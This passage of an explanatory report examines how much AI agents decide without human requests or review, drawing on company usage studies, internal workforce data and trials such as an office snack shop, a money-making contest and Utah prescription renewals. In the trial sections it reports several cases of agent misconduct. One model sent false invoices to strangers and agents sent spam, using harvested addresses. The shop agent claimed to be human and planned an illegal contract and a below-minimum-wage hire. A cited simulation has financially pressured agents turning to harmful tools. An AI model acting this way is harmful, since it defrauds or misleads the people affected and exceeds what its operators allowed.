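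The experienced users are also a self-selected group. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have been more willing than most beginners to trust the agent from the start.

The longest turns grew as well. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January, that threshold had risen to 45 minutes, though it then fell somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, and Anthropic concludes from this that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. It also cites the length of tasks that models complete in tests by the evaluator METR, but concedes that the two measures aren't directly comparable.

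A 45-minute turn is still on-request AI, because somebody asked for the work. The approval figures predate August 2026, when a classifier began approving most of Claude Code's actions by default. A high rate of automatic approval would therefore no longer be evidence that users had chosen it.

### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its reasons for stopping included offering the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for passwords or access (12%) and getting approval before acting (11%).

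These stops are a form of exception handling, and they help because they work even when the user hasn't noticed trouble. How much they help depends on whether the agent stops at the right moments, which Anthropic says it can't establish. Caro-Burnett's model predicts that an AI will hand over too few cases. Counting the questions an agent asked can't test that prediction. Researchers would have to examine sessions that went wrong and look for questions the agent should have asked.

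An agent's question is also useful only if somebody is there to answer it. A programmer at her desk can choose between two approaches in a few seconds, but an agent triggered at three in the morning has to wait until she arrives or choose for itself. An organisation that moves from interactive sessions to scheduled ones therefore has to settle many of these choices in the standing instruction or leave them to the agent.

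### What customers' agents do

The sample of customers' agents comes closer to continuously running AI because it includes agents that work inside other companies' software. Anthropic can't join these agents' actions into sessions, so it had Claude judge each action from its context. Claude found some human involvement in 73% of the actions and at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, in 80%. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step takes longer.

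Anthropic's researchers checked these judgements by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. The share of actions with no human involved was therefore probably higher than 27%. However, a customer's staff may have reviewed the results later, which Anthropic could not see.

Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer. The share of decisions that are irreversible could be much higher, because one decision can involve many actions. If an insurer's agent read 124 pages and then made one payment for each claim, only 0.8% of its actions would be irreversible, but every claim would end in an irreversible payment.

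Anthropic also had Claude score the actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. The most autonomous groups included routine checks that a system was still running (8.0), cryptocurrency trading (7.7), meeting reminders (7.6) and watching an inbox for urgent messages (7.5). A schedule or an incoming message probably started most of these, which makes them the study's clearest sign of continuous AI. All four scored between 1.1 and 2.2 for risk. Three mostly give people information. The trading agents would be making and carrying out decisions, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

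Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field had more than a few per cent. The sample somewhat overstates programming's share because it counts actions, and an agent that edits code takes many of them. Programmers can also test an agent's code by running it. Anthropic warns that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer may take considerable effort.

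### The same output from a chat and from an agent

People may delegate more to agents because they use them for different work. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, part of a series on how people use Claude, compared the same kinds of output across the company's products. A classifier scored how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Scores were low for calculations and translations, because the request largely determines the answer, and high for websites, games and presentations, which involve many choices.

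Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 kinds of output. Across all conversations, the average difference was 0.37 points. The chat figures include Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which may narrow the gap. About a third of the difference arose because people asked the two for different things, and the rest because people delegated more in Claude Code when they wanted the same thing. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

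Better models explain only part of this gap. Claude Code used Opus, Anthropic's more capable model line, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% for chat and Cowork. But when Anthropic looked only at conversations that used Sonnet, a less capable line, a gap of 0.26 points remained. Anthropic suggests that the product matters more than the model. The users may matter too, since someone who opens a programming tool to write a blog post has probably already decided not to discuss each paragraph.

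More delegation didn't always mean less human involvement. Anthropic matched work conversations in chat and Cowork to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. In the best-paid third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, but people also took 1.53 times as many turns.

The five-point scale measures how much freedom the AI has within a task. It doesn't record who started the task or whether anyone read the result before it took effect. A blog post written from a single prompt can score high even though the AI acted on request and the author reads every word before publishing. An AI that rejects insurance claims all night under a strict rule might score low even though it decides continuously.

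### Six agent hours to one

Anthropic has also studied its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The ratio was 19 to 1 in the research departments, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum.

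Park explains that the count of agent hours covers only sessions that employees started themselves and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. If a session splits its work among several subagents, the count adds their hours together. The researchers assumed a 40-hour week for employees, so a ratio of six to one means 240 agent hours per employee per week, which is possible only because agents work in parallel and at night.

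华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* adds that the ratio leaves out agents that run entirely on their own. With these included, agents' total hours had already passed employees' hours in March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian, gives May instead, perhaps because it refers to a different count. The hours of the autonomous agents alone would be more useful for understanding continuous AI.

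Agent hours are also a poor measure of how much human work the agents replaced. In an earlier internal Anthropic survey, 27% of the work employees did with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building extra dashboards.

Output did rise, however, with engineers making 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) per person as in December 2025. Because the company had tripled in size within a year, Wilmers and colleagues tried to isolate the agents' effect by comparing 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code after they began using agents, but they chose when to adopt and may have done so just as they started a large project. Code that agents wrote was no more likely to be deleted or reversed than code that people wrote. This is weaker evidence of quality if nobody has read the code, because people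 reverse only the mistakes they find.

### Attention as the limit

Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person, according to the Fortune report *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits the agents' output. This creates a strong temptation to remove people because, by Amdahl's law, eliminating the waiting would shorten these sessions by about four-fifths, while an infinitely fast model would shorten them by only about a fifth.

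Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not examine whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee. Waiting is a problem only if the result is urgent or the person has nothing better to do in the meantime.

Reading time is a harder limit. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups, and the last column shows how much of a week's output an employee could read in ten hours.

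| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share readable in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

At 250 words a minute, an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read the more than six million words that agents write in a week, and a week has only 168 hours. Not all of it needs to be read, since much of an agent's intermediate writing is of no lasting interest and automatic tests can check code. But staff couldn't follow a rule to read everything. They can check only a selection, which a person or an automated system has to choose.

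At present, the agents don't choose well what to raise with people. One engineer compared them to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. Doctors face a similar problem when software doesn't sort its alerts by severity. Anthropic's staff have responded with more automation, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests and one that reviews another agent's work. This saves employees' attention, but anyone who sees only what the sorting agent passes on depends on both that agent and the one making the request to recognise an exception.

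### From asking to managing

Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for building and supervising agents rather than using them to produce something directly. It includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing work for other agents, and monitoring their progress. Its share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22% in a year, and Hochstein reports 29% for the infrastructure group. An automatic classifier estimated the 22% from 2,000 one-line summaries. The figure is a share of sessions, although Bot Mutiny describes it as a share of employees' time.

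Many employees also have a modest form of continuous AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes personal agents that watch non-technical employees' email and calendars, send them to-do lists and brief them before meetings. These agents mostly comment without being asked and leave the decision to the employee. The median employee's time in meetings with colleagues also rose by 20% in a year, and by 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody, though a company that triples in size would need more meetings anyway.

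Some employees lost tasks to AI. A product design team used to write short texts for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 AI took over the writing, and the team moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic is growing fast, which makes it easier to move people to new work. An insurer with a fixed number of claims might not be able to do the same.

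Newcomers to technical roles have fared worse. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Park reports little change in the non-technical departments, where about a quarter of hires and of staff were junior. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had reduced hiring because of AI. Anthropic tripled in size, however, and if its technical departments grew at the same rate, their number of junior staff still doubled.

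Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and less on technical expertise. Hochstein objects that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors, and Catalini and colleagues predicted a similar shortage of skilled checkers. The new priorities may also be mistaken because judgement about code may be hard to separate from technical expertise. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the strongest programmers found the most hidden defects in an agent's code.

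Outsiders can't check most of these figures, since Anthropic hasn't released the underlying data. Researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the company's motives, with a stock market listing expected within weeks. A company that sells agents benefits if investors believe agents do most of its work. There is less reason to doubt the findings that make agents look demanding, such as the waiting and the unread output, because they don't serve that interest.

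### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 working days of work for each human working day. This ratio doesn't show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic, because the two companies may count differently. It also doesn't describe a typical researcher, because use varied widely. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000.

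A second report followed on 18 November under the same main title. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), this time subtitled "The jagged frontier", covers how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates for tasks that agents finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
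|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate doubled for the shorter tasks in seven months and nearly tripled for the longer ones. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The spread suggests that organisations will stop checking some kinds of task long before others. Monitoring is also the most natural work to leave to an agent, because a training run can go wrong at any hour and most of the job is noticing when it does. But an agent that misses a problem may give no sign of it, and after many nights without an alert, a researcher may assume that no alert means no problem. Only 79% of monitoring tasks succeed without help, so about one in five still goes wrong or needs it.

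The estimates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't show what share of all research agents could do alone. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. A company that counted every successful task as fully delegated would therefore overstate how much its agents do alone.

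Researchers seldom delegated high-level planning, which made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI repeated in November that humans are "still central". Some of the growth in agent use came from researchers asking agents for help they used to get from colleagues. They posted fewer questions in an internal help channel, and one team that used to help colleagues with their experiments in person stopped holding sessions.

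### Counting decisions that nobody requested

Most of these figures exclude non-interactive runs, which matter most for a move to continuous AI. Anthropic's approval rates, interruption rates, turn lengths and six-to-one ratio all come from interactive sessions. Another Anthropic study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, is also limited to interactive sessions. A scheduled run often has no user present to approve or interrupt anything, so an organisation could move much of its work to schedules without affecting these measures.

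Suppose two insurers each receive 1,000 claims a day. At the first, clerks consult an AI on 200 hard claims, and it spends 20 minutes on each. At the second, an AI reviews every claim as it arrives, spends 90 seconds on each, settles 900 and passes 100 to the clerks.

| Measure | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours a day | 67 | 25 |
| Agent hours in interactive sessions | 67 | 0 |
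| Length of a typical run | 20 minutes | 90 seconds |
| Claims the AI took up without a request | 0 | 1,000 |
| Decisions that took effect without a person | 0 | 900 |

The first three measures, which resemble those AI companies publish, make the first insurer look more automated. Only the last two show that the second insurer has handed over its decisions. Both of these measures are necessary, because under prior approval the AI would take up all 1,000 claims without being asked, but no decision would take effect until a clerk approved it.

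AI companies could supply part of this count. Anthropic's scheduled tasks already keep a history of runs, so the company could publish how many began with a schedule, an event or a person. This would be harder for agents that customers build themselves. METR's *exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that a message that looks like a person's request may come from another program. A check of 100 supposedly human messages from METR's most advanced user found no obvious errors, but those were records of programmers at work, and a company's automated systems might be harder to classify.

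The timing of usage is a rough guide to whether AI is running without a person prompting it. In the June Economic Index, the personal share of chat and Cowork conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, as expected of a tool that people use for work. Jobs scheduled to run nightly would stand out against this pattern, but agents that answer customers' emails would not, because customers also write mostly during the day.

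Another method is to read the code that runs an agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring this code for the agent's potential impact and the oversight it receives, without running the agent. An inspector could see whether a payment needs a clerk's approval, but not how many payments the agent makes or whether the clerk reads them.

The organisation that uses the AI is in the best position to count its decisions, because the organisation's own systems record them. An insurer's payment software could record what started each claim, whether the AI or a clerk decided it, and whether anyone opened the file before payment. It could also record how many decisions staff later checked and how many they reversed. An outsider with these records could distinguish an insurer that reviews one closed claim in twenty from one that no longer reviews any.

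## Trials in which an AI ran a business or a service

In a few trials, organisations have had an AI run an operation for weeks or months and published some of what it did. These accounts include details that usage records mostly leave out, such as what the AI decided without asking anyone and who caught its mistakes. The operations range from an office snack shop to renewing medical prescriptions.

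### A shop in an office lunchroom

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Claude's standing instruction, which Willison's *Project Vend* quotes, was that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through Slack, the messaging system Anthropic used.

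The agent chose products, quoted prices and granted discounts without anyone's approval. It couldn't pay suppliers, so a person had to agree to every purchase. People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. This first phase lost money. Employees talked the agent into selling them items, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

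Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend: Phase two*, followed in December 2025. By then the shop had a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The sums were small, with one internal message reporting revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

In the meantime, Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had also given the agent a customer database, a web browser and a display of what it had paid for each item. The agent could now collect a customer's money before ordering, and it could set reminders for itself, which let it write some of its own triggers. A second agent took over custom T-shirts and other branded goods, leaving the first to concentrate on food and drink.

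Anthropic also added a manager, an AI agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Financial decisions needed its prior approval, but it was lax, granting about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging unprompted messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of its manager. Dai and colleagues doubted that a second AI could replace firm rules, because both agents ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses.

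The agents still made serious errors in the second phase. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager agent proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the price moved. A 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, and the agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them about it. After a report of shoplifting, the shop agent began negotiating to hire an employee as its security officer at $10 an hour. That rate is below California's minimum wage, and a colleague again stepped in.

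The rule that a person must make every purchase would not have stopped either mistake when it happened, because the agents were making promises and not yet spending money. An insurer could have the same problem if its AI needed a clerk's approval to pay a claim but could tell a customer that the policy covered the damage. Colleagues noticed these errors by chance rather than in a planned review, because they were following the conversation and one of them knew about onions.

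### Better procedures or better models

Anthropic says that requiring the agent to follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, when a customer requested a new product, the agent quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, it had to research both before replying. Its prices rose and its delivery times lengthened, but both became realistic.

That is a plausible account, but the trial can't confirm it. Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions during the same months and kept adjusting them throughout the second phase. To separate the effects, it would have had to run the old model with the new procedures and the new model with the old ones. The procedures also depended on the new tools, since an agent can't check a supplier's price without a way to look it up.

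Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which would have raised profits even if the AI had stayed the same. It therefore let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test both versions of the shop in their newsroom. The agent there started with $1,000. Tangermann's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists talked it into giving away all its stock, including the console and the fish.

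Publicity can make a trial like this overstate or understate the problems an AI would have in ordinary use. People who know that an AI runs the shop will try tricks they'd never try on a human shopkeeper, so the shop may do worse than it otherwise would. But these people mostly wanted a free snack or a good story, whereas an insurer's AI would face people who could gain thousands of pounds and would keep their methods secret.

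### Shops and companies in 2026

Andon Labs has since moved on to full-size shops and cafés. In June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the vending business was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". He also said that AI agents now hire staff, manage supply chains and pass government labour inspections without a human making the decisions. If he is right, agents have gone from having no authority to hire a security guard to employing people in about six months.

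Petersson has a stake in this conclusion. According to IntuitionLabs, his company's stated mission is to prepare for AI that runs entire businesses with no human in the loop. His comparison with humans would need a similar shop with a human manager and the same products and customers. It would also need to include the time people spend correcting the AI's mistakes in the costs of the AI's shop, because a human shopkeeper would do much of that work as part of the job.

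A trial in September 2026 went far worse. Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and an unrestricted computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). After 72 hours they had earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails. Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it began billing strangers for work it had never done. The experimenters immediately cancelled its invoices, which came to $12,431. Outsiders noticed some of the trouble first, since the providers had blocked the emails and a recipient had complained publicly about the spam.

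Most of the agents were asleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. Running the models still cost about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on real transactions. That is about $133 a day per agent, or $12,000 a quarter, which would have used up most of the $15,000 revenue target of Anthropic's shop.

These models were about a year newer than those in Anthropic's shop, so a better model is evidently not enough to make a business work. But the trials differed in more than their procedures. Anthropic's agent had a stocked fridge and an office full of potential customers, whereas Bottleneck Labs' agents had three days to think of a business and find a customer. Few people would have made a profit in that time either, but most would not have sent false invoices, as happened in this trial.

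In *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), agents ran simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Ordinary coordination failures between agents could put a business into debt, and the pressure to recover the losses could then lead the agents to choose different tools, often harmful ones. Qwen's switch to invoices after losing its email fits this pattern, though a single run can't show that pressure was the cause. For employers, this implies that an instruction that names only a profit target is most dangerous when the business is doing badly.

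### Agents that trade books

Anthropic has also tested agents that act for individuals. In its Project Deal, employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel, where each turn went to a randomly chosen agent. Nobody could intervene once the market was running. The employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. An agent then traded on their behalf. Each person made only one request, and all the offers and deals that followed took effect without further requests.

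Participants also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its person's preferences. An agent put two books in the same order as its person 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. It found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

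Without the rankings, this failure would have been hard to notice. A reader who goes home with a fairly good book doesn't know that a better one was on offer, and the agent has no reason to report a problem. Likewise, someone whose agent buys insurance or books travel sees only the deal it made, so they can't easily tell whether it missed a better one.

Project Swap also offers better evidence than the shop on the effects of models and instructions. Anthropic re-ran every market dozens of times, varying both, and found that the model made more difference to how well an agent negotiated. This is consistent with what Anthropic concluded about its shop, because telling an agent how to bargain only changes its manner, while making it look up a price before quoting one gives it information it lacked. A better model is likely to help with bargaining, but it can't account for someone's dislike of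 crime novels if nobody has mentioned it.

The stakes were very low because people were giving the books away. Everyone involved also worked for the company that makes the agents. The trial therefore can't show whether people would accept a deal they disliked on a car or a flat.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions by answering questions from an AI made by Doctronic. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with Doctronic set a term of 12 months.

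The AI handles only patients who are in Utah and already have a prescription from a licensed provider. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191 eligible medicines, including psychiatric drugs and contraceptives but no injections. According to the state's page on the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or supply addictive drugs. The patient's request starts the process, much like a claim arriving at the insurer, and no doctor has to ask the AI for anything.

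The plan reduces human review of the AI's prescription renewals in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says that Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal is issued, and in the second stage review the next 1,000 afterwards. HLTH (2026) instead says that 10% of cases are checked in the second stage. In the last stage, the AI decides alone, refers cases to a clinician under its own rules, and is audited at random.

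Seven months into the trial, doctors were still approving every renewal. Doctronic's results for the first five months therefore describe an AI that proposed renewals, although the trial is known for an AI that grants them. Converted to 100 requests, Fierce Healthcare's figures come to roughly this:

| The AI's proposal | The doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
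| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought this overly cautious | 9 |

Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors. It counted a renewal as correct if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first hadn't approved, so the second review could raise the first doctors' 91% rate but not lower it. The doctors worked for Doctronic. The state is now having ten volunteer clinicians review the data.

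The results are still unusually informative about exception handling, because doctors looked at every case and could see both the renewals the AI wrongly proposed and the cases it needlessly referred to them. Doctronic's AI proposed some renewals that neither doctor would approve, but, contrary to Caro-Burnett's prediction, it referred more cases that doctors thought it could have handled. The company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said it can tune the system to approve more. That would spare doctors some work but might also let through more renewals that they would have stopped. Once doctors no longer see every case, the company will learn of such mistakes only from the cases it samples or from patients who come to harm.

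An AI also can't refer a case onward because of information it doesn't have. Nonalgorithmic cites a JAMA Internal Medicine article in which Jaiswal and colleagues found no evidence in the public documents that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some of the eligible medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require regular blood tests. The state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' health records, and compares the benefits with what doctors normally know when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may also renew a prescription without checking much, but a doctor who has the records can open them when something seems odd.

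Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every refill. This was a good answer at the time, but the trial is designed to remove that safeguard.

Doctronic has a financial reason to remove the doctor's review. A patient pays $4 for a renewal, which covers two minutes of work by a doctor who earns $120 an hour. Doctronic can pay for these reviews during a trial, but it could hardly build a business on them at that price.

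In a second renewal trial, by the company Legion, doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the state lets monthly random samples replace the reviews, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements, so an AI that doctors disagreed with 4% of the time would have about a 3% chance of passing. If Legion counts agreement in the same way as Doctronic, neither Doctronic's 91% nor its 97% would have met that threshold. Legion's AI must also pass a patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person.

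Later figures, which Nonalgorithmic takes from the radio station KUER, show that the Doctronic trial is small. It received 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. In the first five months, the AI had proposed to renew 72%, so many requests probably ended before it made any proposal. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns after both doctors disagreed with the AI.

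The state is expanding the programme anyway. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports new trials that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) adds that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined. Results from outside evaluators should be more trustworthy than figures from a company's own doctors.

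The state will still need many more cases. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but even if none of 600 patients had come to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 200. Nobody has randomly assigned patients to the AI or to their usual doctor either, so the state can't tell whether the AI's renewals are more dangerous than a doctor's, or safer than letting patients run out of medicine while they wait for an appointment.

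## What firms and workers report in surveys and interviews

Few employers publish usage records or let outsiders watch a trial, so much of what is known about ordinary companies comes from asking them. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% said they used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). The share of employees can be higher than the share of businesses because a five-person plumbing firm counts as much as a bank in the Census figures, and because employees can use AI that their employer hasn't adopted. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported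 some effect on operating profit from AI, a share that had stopped growing.

None of these figures counts decisions that AI makes without a request. An insurer would say it used AI at every stage of the claims desk, from consultation to later review. Gallup's measure could even fall as the insurer automates, because a clerk who consults an AI every day may have no reason to open it once it settles claims as they arrive.

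Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* says that 57% of organisations use agents for multi-stage work, and 16% use them for processes that cross departments or run end to end. These figures come closer to measuring continuous decision-making, but even a long process can start with a person's request and stop for approval. A more useful survey would measure what share of last month's decisions took effect before anyone looked at them.

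### Automation from above, from below and by reorganising

Interviews give more detail about how the work changes. Three Anthropic economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies for *Working with AI* (2026). The companies were all Anthropic customers and included manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose a varied rather than a representative sample. Only some of the companies they approached agreed to take part, according to a ChatGPT summary of the study that De Villa (2026) published in *Anthropic describes current organizational situations*. The sample therefore probably leaves out companies that had tried AI and given up.

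Anthropic describes three patterns of adoption. In the first, managers choose a process and automate it. One company introduced an agent that checks documents against its approval rules, hoping to double the output of its human reviewers. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), published on a Chinese business news site, reports that managers then struggled to persuade the reviewers to take on twice the work. Some finished a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. The managers considered offering gift cards for faster work, but these would reward reviewers who approve whatever the agent proposes as well as those who use it well.

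In the second pattern, employees experiment on their own. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, used Claude to build a program that monitors filtration rates. The inspector learned only from Claude that the language was called Python. Faisal reports that the researchers could classify about 100 examples of AI-built software, and that 80% of these automated tasks people had done by hand.

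On-request AI can therefore produce automation that runs continuously. The inspector asks for help a few times, and the program can then monitor the filters every day without using AI. AI companies' usage records would show only those few requests, not what the program did later.

Somebody also has to maintain such programs. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard but gave up because a ready-made one cost only $30 to $100 a month and a recruiting manager couldn't also work as a software engineer. At other companies, enthusiasts shifted work to their colleagues. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions sent to the IT department, which take much longer to deal with than the few seconds the sender spends on them.

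The third pattern is reorganisation. Some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester so that one person could handle a product from start to finish. Others moved staff to work there had never been time for. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every building site each morning, note its progress and compile a daily report for clients. An agent now does this, and he spends the time discussing more important matters with clients.

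This is the study's clearest example of routine work that no longer needs a person to start it. If the project manager reads each report before it goes out, his role is now to approve them. Otherwise, a client may be the first to notice a mistake. He may also no longer hear a foreman hesitate when asked about Friday's delivery, which the reports never captured.

Interviewees rated AI as more valuable where their company had reorganised more around it. But these ratings are self-reported, and a company may reorganise around a use of AI because it already works. *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a description of the approach as moving people to tasks "that AI can’t yet accomplish". The word "yet" matters to employees because an agent that collects site reports this year might discuss them with clients next year.

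### Fewer hires and few layoffs

The 58 companies described these effects on jobs, and some described more than one:

| Effect of AI | Companies |
|---|---|
| Hired less | About two-thirds |
| Hired more, mainly to introduce and support AI | 10 |
| Cut work done by contractors | 9 |
| Pushed out employees who refused to use AI | 5 |
| Eliminated a position, and someone lost a job | 2 |

Most of the companies that hired less were growing and found they needed fewer new people than expected. In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, Neely (2026) reports that about a third of the reductions came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned. He adds that the company with the document-checking agent cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%.

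The percentage cut in planned hiring overstates the effect on the size of the workforce. If a department of 100 reviewers planned to hire 20 more but hires only two, it has cut planned hiring by 90%, but it ends up only 15% smaller than planned. Researchers can't interview the people it would have hired, who don't know that they missed out on a job.

Cuts to contractors are easier to count but don't appear as layoffs either. 虎嗅网 reports that one financial company dropped more than 100 overseas contractors who had worked on data and software. Six start-ups estimated that without AI they would need four times as many staff on average. These estimates are guesses about a hypothetical situation, and the people who made them have an interest in appearing efficient.

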